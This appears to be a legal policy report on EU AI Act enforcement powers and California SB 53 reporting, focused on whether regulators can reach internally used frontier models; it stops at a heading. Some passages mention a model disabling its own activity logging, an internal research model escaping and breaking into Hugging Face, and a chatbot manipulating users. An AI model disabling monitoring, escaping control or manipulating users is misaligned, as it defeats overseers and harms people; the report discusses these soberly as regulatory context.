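*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office had trouble getting access to some models before August 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos. After the Mythos revelations, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary once the office's powers took effect (Agence Europe). The legal obstacle is now largely gone, and the main constraint is the number of people who can do the testing.

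*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that the office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Not all of these people test models, and those who do also have to read safety frameworks, assess replies to information requests and follow up incidents.

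Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance teams together have 72. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to these two teams, the total would be 110, still 50 short of the recommendation. The Digital Omnibus has also given the office more work, including supervision of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

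Recruitment has also been slow. The post of head of AI safety was vacant from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). The office has since filled the post of lead scientific adviser with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, whose responsibilities include model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It has also advertised about 40 contract positions in two units (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

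Soon after the model rules began to apply in August 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models, started with £100 million and had more freedom from civil service hiring rules. At least two AI Office staff had moved there that year.

With so few people, the office could not examine every model in depth. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. That seems sensible, since those models probably pose the greatest risks and one thorough evaluation could occupy much of a small team for months.

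Outside experts could do more of the testing. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The AI Office will hold a workshop on them in January 2027. It wants advice on whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, records of how staff use them, and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long a company should be able to delay publication of the findings, and who should settle disputes if evaluators want to widen their investigation.

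## On-site inspections under the amended EU AI Act

An inspection lets officials search a company's files themselves, which they cannot do when the Commission requests documents or tests a model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office the power to inspect on 27 July 2026. This power covers certain AI systems but not the general-purpose models they run on.

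The AI Act deals with models and systems in separate sections. Articles 88 to 94, which cover enforcement for models, don't mention entering a building, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists no such power over model providers. Article 89 lets the AI Office take "necessary actions" to monitor these providers, but a court would probably not read a right to search offices into such a general phrase, especially now that the Act spells out that right for systems.

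A frontier developer usually provides both AI systems and AI models. OpenAI, for example, provides the ChatGPT system and the GPT model that writes its answers. Officials may therefore be able to enter OpenAI's offices in the EU to check compliance with one legal duty but not another.

### Systems under the AI Office's supervision

Article 75(1) makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or two providers in the same "undertaking", supply both the model and the system. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as an AI assistant inside Instagram.

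If an Austrian start-up builds a legal research tool on Anthropic's Claude, an Austrian authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model. The AI Office supervises Anthropic's own Claude app.

National authorities keep some systems even when one company makes both the system and the model:

- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys
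- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide, within limits
- systems for use in the administration of justice

The office also supervises companies that use their own systems, though it is a separate question whether a developer has "put into service" a tool built only for its own staff. National authorities supervise other users, such as a law firm with a ChatGPT subscription.

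The Act does not define "undertaking". In comments that the Council of the EU collected in early 2026, Czechia called the term unclear, and Italy suggested "group" if the aim was to cover every company under common economic control. The final text kept "undertaking", which CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) paraphrases as "corporate group". EU competition law uses the same word for a single economic unit, which usually depends on one company controlling another. On that reading, a large minority stake in a model developer would probably not bring the investor's own products under the AI Office.

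### Simple requests and binding decisions

For AI systems, Article 75a distinguishes, as EU competition law does, between simple requests, which a company can ignore, and formal decisions, which it must answer. An answer to either must be accurate, and an answer to a decision must also be complete. The company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 91, which covers AI models, does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions.

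The office can also demand the documentation and the training and test data behind a high-risk system. The consolidated Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows access to source code only if the code is necessary to assess a high-risk system and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 92 sets no such conditions for a model's source code, so the office has more power to obtain source code for models than for systems.

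Before or after a visit, the office can also order a company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works, and can separately order the company to keep data. If a company normally deletes its chatbot's activity logs after 30 days, a retention order would stop the deletion while officials decide what they need. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent order for models.

### What officials can do on the premises

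The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a formal investigation, but it can use its powers earlier, on its own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain.

Before an inspection, the office must notify the national authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. When it inspects, it must tell the company what it is investigating and why, which fines apply, and that the company can go to court. It does not have to warn the company in advance, and the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, on which the power rests, provides for unannounced inspections.

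During an inspection, officials can:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine books, data and other material relevant to their tasks, however the company stores them
- take copies
- ask staff to explain facts or documents, and record the answers
- seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares the Act's inspection powers to those in competition law, which the Commission has used to raid companies for decades. The Act's powers are slightly narrower because Article 75a covers only the company's own property, while competition officials can also search private homes with a court's permission.

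Suppose the AI Office suspects that a companion chatbot manipulates lonely users into spending money they cannot afford. The Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. If the office sent a written request, the company would have time to prepare its answer with lawyers. In an inspection, inspectors could search the product team's messages, find an experiment they had not known about, and ask the manager about it the same afternoon. If the search took two days, they could seal the room overnight.

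The office can also inspect remotely, bring in outside experts and auditors, or ask a national authority to inspect under national law. Outside help matters because the office has few staff.

### Police and judges

If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office, calling in the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge to authorise the inspection, the office must apply for permission. It can also apply as a precaution, before any obstruction occurs.

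The judge checks that the proposed coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do so, the judge can ask why the office suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be, and how the company was involved. But the judge cannot decide whether the investigation is necessary or demand information from the office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether the office's decision is lawful.

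For example, an Irish judge could ask why officials needed to seal an entire floor to check how a product labels its images, and could find the measure excessive. The judge could not, however, refuse permission on the grounds that the office had no need to investigate the labels. A company would have to raise that objection in the EU courts, which would probably not rule until after the officials had left with their copies.

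### Fines, daily penalties and commitments

As in cases about models, the AI Office must send the company preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. Article 99 sets three maximums:

| Conduct | Maximum fine: share of worldwide annual turnover or fixed amount, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Using a prohibited AI practice | 7% or €35 million |
| Breaching another duty, defying a binding request or inspection, or breaking a binding commitment | 3% or €15 million |
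| Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million |

Under Article 101, model providers face the same maximum fine for misleading the Commission as for breaching a duty. Article 99 sets a lower maximum for misleading answers, which weakens the incentive to be honest. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion if it admitted a prohibited practice, while lying about it would add at most €1 billion if the office found out. The maximum for open refusal is also higher than for a misleading answer, at €3 billion. Inspections partly offset this weaker incentive, since officials can compare what staff tell them with the company's records.

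Small companies face much lower maximum fines under Article 99, because the lower of the two figures applies to them. A start-up with 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €1.2 million for most breaches involving a system, but up to €15 million as a model provider.

The office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day that it refuses an inspection, ignores a binding request or fails to give correct and complete explanations. For the company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is up to about €13.7 million a day. After 219 days at the maximum rate, the total would exceed the largest fine for refusing an inspection. The Act sets no comparable daily rate for withholding documents about a model. The office can also recover the full cost of its work on any breach from the company responsible.

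Article 75b allows binding commitments, as Article 93 does for models. For example, a company under formal investigation might promise to label all AI-generated images within three months. If a promise would not ensure compliance, the office must reject it and give its reasons. The office can reopen a settled case if the company breaks its promise, the facts change materially, or the company gave incomplete or misleading information.

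Article 75d protects the company's rights of defence. The company can see the office's file under terms negotiated with the office, except for confidential information, internal documents and correspondence with national authorities. The office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the company's name and any penalty. Under Article 75c, the basic five-year time limit and the Court of Justice's power to change a fine are the same as those for models.

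### How member states shaped the power

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 left the details of these enforcement powers to an implementing act. The Commission would have drafted this secondary legislation itself, so it would largely have defined its own powers of investigation.

The member states put the powers into the Act instead. According to a January 2026 note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the new Article 75a drew on the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the market surveillance regulation. The draft also removed critical infrastructure from the AI Office's remit.

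The next draft, in February, made formal investigations optional. Agence Europe reported that the office would previously have had to open one whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) describes a plan to let the office hand whole cases to national authorities. The final text lets it delegate only fact-finding, such as an inspection.

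Some governments still thought the office had too much power. Estonia called the office's exclusive role legally questionable and wanted to limit it to cross-border cases. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, urged caution about further centralisation until the EU had assessed how a similar division of powers worked under the Digital Services Act. Sweden wanted national authorities to be able to refuse requests for help that would disrupt their own work. The final text includes none of these changes.

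Governments had more success in protecting particular sectors. In March, another note from the Council of the EU extended the exceptions to law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions. It also added time limits, access to the file and the publication of decisions. The European Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

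### Duties that officials can inspect now

An inspection must concern a duty that already applies to the system. The Omnibus postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, so inspections can cover fairly few duties for now.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Avoid the original prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
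| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Avoid supplying or using AI systems to make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
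| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A provider can also break the ban on sexual images with a general image generator that it didn't intend for making them, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the product lacks reasonable safeguards. Whether safeguards were reasonable depends partly on what the company knew about misuse and when it knew, which officials could establish from internal messages and test results.

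When the high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027, systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long for frontier developers, who update their products often.

None of the duties in force concerns the catastrophic risks of a frontier model. The staff memo in the earlier example, about a model switching off its activity records, is relevant to a model provider's duties under Article 55. The AI Office can therefore request the memo, but it cannot enter the company's offices to look for it.

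Officials might still come across the memo while inspecting the company's image labels. Article 75a allows them to examine only material relevant to their tasks, so the company could object that the memo was outside the inspection's scope. But the article also allows the office to use what it collects for the purpose of "this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. The Commission could argue that this allows it to use the memo, or at least to request it formally under Article 91.

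### Offices outside the EU

Officials can enter premises only in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, so Mistral, which is based in Paris, is more exposed to a search than its larger American competitors.

The American companies have offices in the EU, but what officials could find there would depend partly on which files local staff can open. The power covers data in any storage medium, so officials in Dublin could reasonably ask to see files on an American server that employees there use every day. The Act does not specify whether they could demand files that only colleagues in California can open. A company could limit what an inspection could reach by restricting its European staff's access to sensitive research. The AI Office would then have to order the company to supply the material, and rely on fines and daily penalties if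 it refused.

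## Whether the EU powers reach models that are never released

No article of the EU AI Act states whether the Commission's powers cover a general-purpose model that its developer uses but never releases. The answer depends on how the Commission and the courts read a few definitions and one recital. The Act clearly covers some AI systems that companies build for their own use, but it is much less clear about models. This matters because Articles 91 and 92, which let the Commission demand safety documents and run tests, concern models.

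### What the text covers

Article 2(1) covers these companies, among others:

- providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters (point a)
- deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, if they are in the EU (point b)
- providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone in the EU uses their AI system's output (point c)

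Models appear only in point (a), and only when a provider places them on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free. A company can put a system into service without any customers, because putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act has no such rule for models.

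Several provisions exclude research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, but the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows no changes to Article 2(6) or 2(8) from the Digital Omnibus.

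### Recital 97

Recital 97 deals most directly with a company's use of its own model. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. This stops a company from avoiding the rules on models by selling only finished products.

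The recital then exempts from the duties on models any "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A company that used its own model to summarise staff meetings would probably qualify, but one that used it to reject job applicants would not, because that affects the applicants' rights.

According to the next sentence of the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, because of the harm they could do. Most frontier models are in this class, so the Commission could argue that the exception for internal processes never applies to them. A developer could reply that Article 2 covers only models on the market, that a recital cannot widen an article, and that the "relevant" duties are those that already apply. Both readings are reasonable, and the Court of Justice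 has not chosen between them.

### Four arguments for covering internal use

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways to bring internal use under Article 2(1). All four concern AI systems, and Pistillo relies mainly on recital 97 to extend them to models.

The strongest argument rests on the phrase "for own use in the Union". If a developer gives its staff in Paris a coding agent it built for them, it has supplied a system for its own use and for the system's intended purpose. It is less clear what counts as use "in the Union" when the employee is in Paris and the servers are in Oregon. The Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, ties putting into service to the first use by the end user within the EU, which suggests that where the employee is matters more than where the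 servers are.

Pistillo also suggests that a company could place a system on the market by using it in its own business. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and another EU law, Regulation 2023/1115, expressly counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. But the AI Act has no such wording, and the argument would make "placing on the market" cover almost everything that "putting into service" covers. Pistillo acknowledges that this reading strains the natural meaning of the words.

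A developer's Paris office that uses an internal system is a deployer in the EU, whoever built the system. However, deployers have few duties. These mostly concern high-risk systems and telling people that they are dealing with AI, and none requires a company to test a model for catastrophic risks.

Finally, the Act could apply because a system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a developer runs an AI research agent only in California and sends the agent's findings to its Paris staff, who use them in their own experiments. Recital 22 narrows this rule to output that the company intends for use in the EU, which would exclude findings that reached Paris by accident but not findings the company sent to its own staff there.

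### The case against covering models

The main objection is that a company can put a system into service, but not a model. Pistillo replies that developers rarely use a model on its own. To write software or run experiments, a model needs tools, files and permissions, and adding these makes it part of an AI system. For example, Google DeepMind built its Gemini models into AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that made the company's data centres more efficient and improved the training of the Gemini models. Once staff in the EU use such a system, recital 97 would treat the model inside it as placed on the market.

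Pistillo adds that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but would not apply its systemic-risk rules to the company's most powerful general-purpose model.

This reply is convincing except that it does not overcome the recital's exception for internal processes, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The exception applies "in any case", so it presumably covers models inside AI systems too. To bring an internal frontier model under the Act, the Commission would have to show that the process was essential to a product or affected people's rights, or persuade a court that the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

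The definition in Article 3(63) creates another difficulty for models that do AI research. If staff use an unreleased model to design its successor, the developer could say that the model is being used for research before reaching the market, and so is not legally a "general-purpose AI model". The Commission could reply that Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping, so it would not protect a model that also drafted contracts for the legal department. The Commission could also argue that the exclusion covers research on an unfinished model, not research that a finished model carries out, but the text does not settle this.

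### When research is scientific

Article 2(6) could exempt even a system that staff use in the EU, but only if the company developed the system or model specifically for scientific research and uses it for nothing else. Recital 25 confirms that other AI systems remain under the Act when people use them for research. A general-purpose model that does research and also writes product code would not qualify for the exemption.

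A model that a company trained only to improve its other models is a harder case because the Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals law, to distinguish the two. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Its definition of product-oriented research includes developing a substance further or scaling up production.

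By analogy, Pistillo would exempt small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the failure, and models built to study how neural networks work. Research into better ways to train the next commercial model, or to use computer chips more efficiently, would count as product-oriented.

The analogy is useful but far from conclusive. Some plainly scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, whose Higgs boson paper had about 3,000 authors. In EU data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded research. A project's purpose can also change, as when a company discovers a new learning method in basic research and uses it in its next product a year later. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission might adopt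 a wider definition that includes very large projects.

Article 2(8) offers less protection for a model already in use. It exempts work on a system before the company puts it into service, and Pistillo argues that this period ends when internal use begins. Recital 25 supports him, because the Act applies once a company puts the resulting system into service. However, the line between testing and use is unclear. An engineer who tries a new coding agent on real software and keeps the code is arguably doing both.

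### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come closest to an official answer. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight involve making the model available to others, for instance through an API, a chatbot or a mobile app. The ninth is a company's internal use of a model, if the process is essential to something the company supplies to others or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites this example in support of covering internal use, but leaves out its two conditions. Under those conditions, the example covers some internal uses and implies that others fall outside the Act.

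The guidelines also define a single model broadly. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a huge body of data. It treats everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model, before and after release. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout this lifecycle.

If a company releases a model after six months of internal use, the Commission can therefore ask how it managed the risks during those six months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about that long before releasing it. But the Commission might get the answer only after the internal use had ended, and a company that never released its model could argue that the lifecycle duties never applied.

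### Notification during training

The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can give it much earlier warning. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate the computing power for a large training run before starting it. If the estimate exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of making it.

For example, a company that estimated on 1 February that a training run starting on 1 March would take 3 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 February, before the run began. It would have to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it reached it. If it failed to notify the Commission, the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company.

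The guidelines do not mention models that a company plans to keep internal. On its website, the European Commission tells providers to notify it when they know they are "developing" one of the most advanced models, which suggests that the duty applies before release. But the duty falls on providers, and a company that had decided never to place a model on the market could argue that it was not the provider of that model, even if it sold others.

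In practice, few companies could be sure so early that they would never release a model. Frontier models are expensive to train, so most developers probably want to keep the option of selling them. A company that skipped the notification and released the model a year later would have to explain why it had not foreseen the release.

### The Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice covers internal use more extensively than the Act does. According to Pistillo, signatories must assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself.

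The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It must also describe both the versions the company uses and those it sells. If a company sells a chatbot but gives its own engineers a version without safeguards, the report should cover both and explain how their risks differ.

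Signatories to the Code write a Model Report when they are about to place a model on the market. The Code gives the Commission good information about internal use before and after a release, but it does not clearly require a report on a model that the company never intends to release. The Code also cannot extend the Act to models that the Act does not cover.

### What officials have said since the Hugging Face incident

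The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made the question urgent. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that an internal-only research model had the largest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house.

Commission officials have avoided claiming power over all internal models. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that on 9 October, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Five days later, an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026): "We won't enforce in the testing phase". The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.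 Hugging Face has customers in that market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during a test.

On the escape alone, Scannell's reading fits the text better. Article 2 does not mention effects on the EU market. A company puts a system into service by supplying it for an intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agent to enter Hugging Face. A company also does not "use" an agent's output, in any ordinary sense, when the agent breaks into its servers. The Commission might point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside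 the laboratory.

The Commission would have a firmer basis if staff in the EU had already been using the research model in their work, if the model had supported a product on sale there, or if OpenAI released it later. It could also ask what the incident revealed about the safety practices OpenAI applies to its released models.

Official descriptions of the research exemption also vary. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says it covers research, development and prototyping before a system or model is "released on the market". A developer could cite this wording to argue that the exemption lasts until public release. But Article 2(8) also ends the exemption when a company puts a system into service, and the article prevails over a website summary.

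### Limited releases

The Commission has also sought access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos after months of requests, The Next Web reported. The New Indian Express reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

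This access was negotiated, so it is little evidence of the Commission's legal powers over a model that no outsider can use. The Act sets no minimum number of customers. One of the nine examples in the guidelines is copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, so a commercial release to a single bank in Frankfurt could be enough to bring the model under the Act. A developer that wanted to keep a model outside the Act would have to withhold it from all customers in the EU, including its most trusted ones.

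### Three cases

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, builds it into a coding agent and never releases the model or the agent. The company's other models are set aside for now.

| Who uses the model, and for what | Documents (Article 91) | Tests (Article 92) | Inspection (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in California, for internal research | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No |
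| Staff in Dublin, for internal research | Arguable | Arguable | Yes, but only over duties on AI systems |
| Staff in California, to write the code of a product sold in Europe | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Only in the EU, and only over duties on AI systems |

If only staff in California use the model and the agent, and the company has supplied neither in the EU, the Commission could not reach them even by relying on the sentence in recital 97 about models with systemic risk, because Article 2 still requires a link to the EU.

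Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach." If the California team sent the agent's findings to colleagues in Dublin, the rule on output could bring the agent under the Act as an AI system. The duties on models would still be hard to apply, because the company would not have put the agent into service in the EU.

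If the company's staff in Dublin use the agent, the company has supplied an AI system for its own use in the EU. The AI Office supervises the system because the company made both it and the underlying model, and officials could enter the Dublin office. But they could only check compliance with duties that apply to the agent, and few do. If managers used it to infer from employees' faces on video calls whether they were bored, the AI Office could investigate a breach of the ban on reading emotions at work. If engineers used it only to write experimental code, there would be little to inspect beyond the company's measures on AI literacy.

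The Commission's power to demand documents about the model, or test it, depends on recital 97. The Commission would argue that the model counts as placed on the market because the agent contains it, and that models with systemic risk are always covered. The company would answer that its research is a purely internal process and that the model is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's case would be stronger if the Dublin staff also used the model to screen job applicants, because that would affect the applicants' rights and is clearly not research.

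The company could avoid the dispute by blocking access from Ireland. The engineers in California would continue as before, and the model would be just as likely to escape their control or help build a dangerous successor. An employee's location is a poor test of whether a regulator should be able to ask questions about a global risk.

**Code for a product sold in Europe.** Suppose the California staff use the agent to write most of the code for an accounting program with customers in Germany. The guidelines' ninth example fits this case well, because writing the code is essential to providing the program. It should not matter that the company's engineers could have written the code themselves or used another model, because the test in the guidelines is whether the process, rather than the model, is essential.

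The rule on output supports the same conclusion, since German customers run code that the agent produced. The Commission could therefore probably request the company's risk assessments and then seek access to the model, without sending anyone to an office in California.

The company would still have a serious argument in court, because Article 3 defines placing on the market as supplying the *model* for distribution or use on the EU market, and here only the program reaches Europe. If the court adopted this literal reading, the ninth example would apply mainly to models that staff use inside the EU.

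An inspection would add little, because an ordinary accounting program is not an AI system and the agent and its records are in California. If the product were a chatbot, officials could inspect the company's EU offices to check compliance with the rules for the chatbot itself, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

### Asking about a successor through a released model

The large developers all sell models in Europe, so the Commission can already send them requests. Article 91 addresses these requests to the provider "of the general-purpose AI model concerned", which a developer could read as limiting them to the released model. The Commission could reply that it may ask for whatever it needs to assess whether the *provider* complies with the Act, and that assessing how a company handles one model can require information about another.

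How far this argument goes depends first on how the released and unreleased models are related. Suppose a company sells Model A and secretly uses Model B. If it made B by training A further, the guidelines treat them as one model, and the Commission can ask about B directly. The same may be true if the company made A by distilling B. Developers often use distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on a large model's answers. The guidelines mention distillation as a reason to interpret "model" broadly, but they do not state that the two models always count as one.

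If B comes from a new pre-training run, it is a different model with its own lifecycle. The Commission would then have to connect its questions to A, or to a duty that the company already has. It could probably ask:

- whether B generated A's training data, since the technical documentation must cover the origin of that data
- whether the company uses B to test A or monitor its behaviour, since A's risk assessment would then depend on B's reliability
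- whether B can reach the servers that store A's weights, since the provider must protect A from theft
- how much computing power the company has used or reserved for B, to check whether it should have notified the Commission

The last question could be the most useful, because a company cannot show that it has met its notification duty without revealing something about the models it is training. If it replied that B was for internal use only, the Commission would at least learn that B existed.

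The link to A gets weaker as the questions become more specific to B. Suppose the safety staff's memo, which described a model switching off its activity records in four of 200 trials, was about B. If A ran with the same monitoring software, the Commission could argue that it needed the memo to judge whether A might do the same. If B ran with different software and was used only for internal research, the company could more plausibly refuse. The Commission could not justify a request by a general wish to know what the company will build next.

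Article 92 is less flexible. It gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so evaluating A does not give it a right to test B. The Commission could ask for the results of the company's own tests of B if they were relevant to A, but it would need to show that B was covered before it could test B itself.

The Commission has already asked about an incident involving an unreleased model. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews reported in October covered the Hugging Face break-in, in which a research model that OpenAI used only internally took part.

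## What California's SB 53 makes developers file and what the attorney general can enforce

California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, so the state avoids most of the arguments over definitions that the EU faces. But the state learns little beyond what developers write for it. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), as enacted, creates five channels for information but gives the state no power to demand a document, order an audit or test a model.

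| Channel | Who uses it | When | Who receives it | Covers a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Always in force, with a yearly review | The public | Yes |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Before or when they deploy a model | The public | No |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | OES | Yes |
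| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | OES | Yes |
| Whistleblower report | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Whenever they have reasonable cause | The attorney general, a federal authority or the company | Yes |

### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, several of which concern models that people outside the company may not have seen. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It should therefore cover what the company does if a model turns off the logging of its own activity.

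SB 53 sets no standard for the measures in a developer's framework, but a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. A promise to suspend any model that disables its monitoring therefore creates a legal duty to do so, whereas a developer can keep a promise to consider appropriate measures by doing very little.

The company can also change the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It could relax a rule on 1 March, start using a model on 2 March that the old rule would have blocked, and tell the public on 31 March.

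The transparency report is due only when a company deploys a model. Use by the company's own staff does not count as deployment, but use by a single outside customer does. For example, a developer that lets one bank use a model to find flaws in the bank's software has deployed the model.

A large developer's report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. The report can be a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a new model's abilities and risks.

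### Summaries of internal-use assessments

For a model used only inside the company, the most informative regular filing is the summary sent to OES. A company that files on 1 January and starts using a new model the next day may not have to mention it until April. If the company sets its own schedule, the law gives OES no procedure for rejecting an unreasonable one.

In August 2026, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). The assessment behind such a decision belongs in the developer's next summary to OES. SB 53 requires a public report only at deployment, so OpenAI's public statement was voluntary.

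The duty applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly a company must assess that risk. The framework partly fills this gap, because the company must describe in it how it assesses internal use and then do what it described. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a duty to report only the assessments a company carries out, with no standard for their quality, can give it a reason to do fewer and weaker ones.

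OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows OES and the attorney general to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it has no such provision for the summaries. So it is unclear whether OES can show them to the attorney general, the only official who can sue over a missing or misleading summary. OES could argue that the attorney general's lawyers have a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

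### What the state cannot demand

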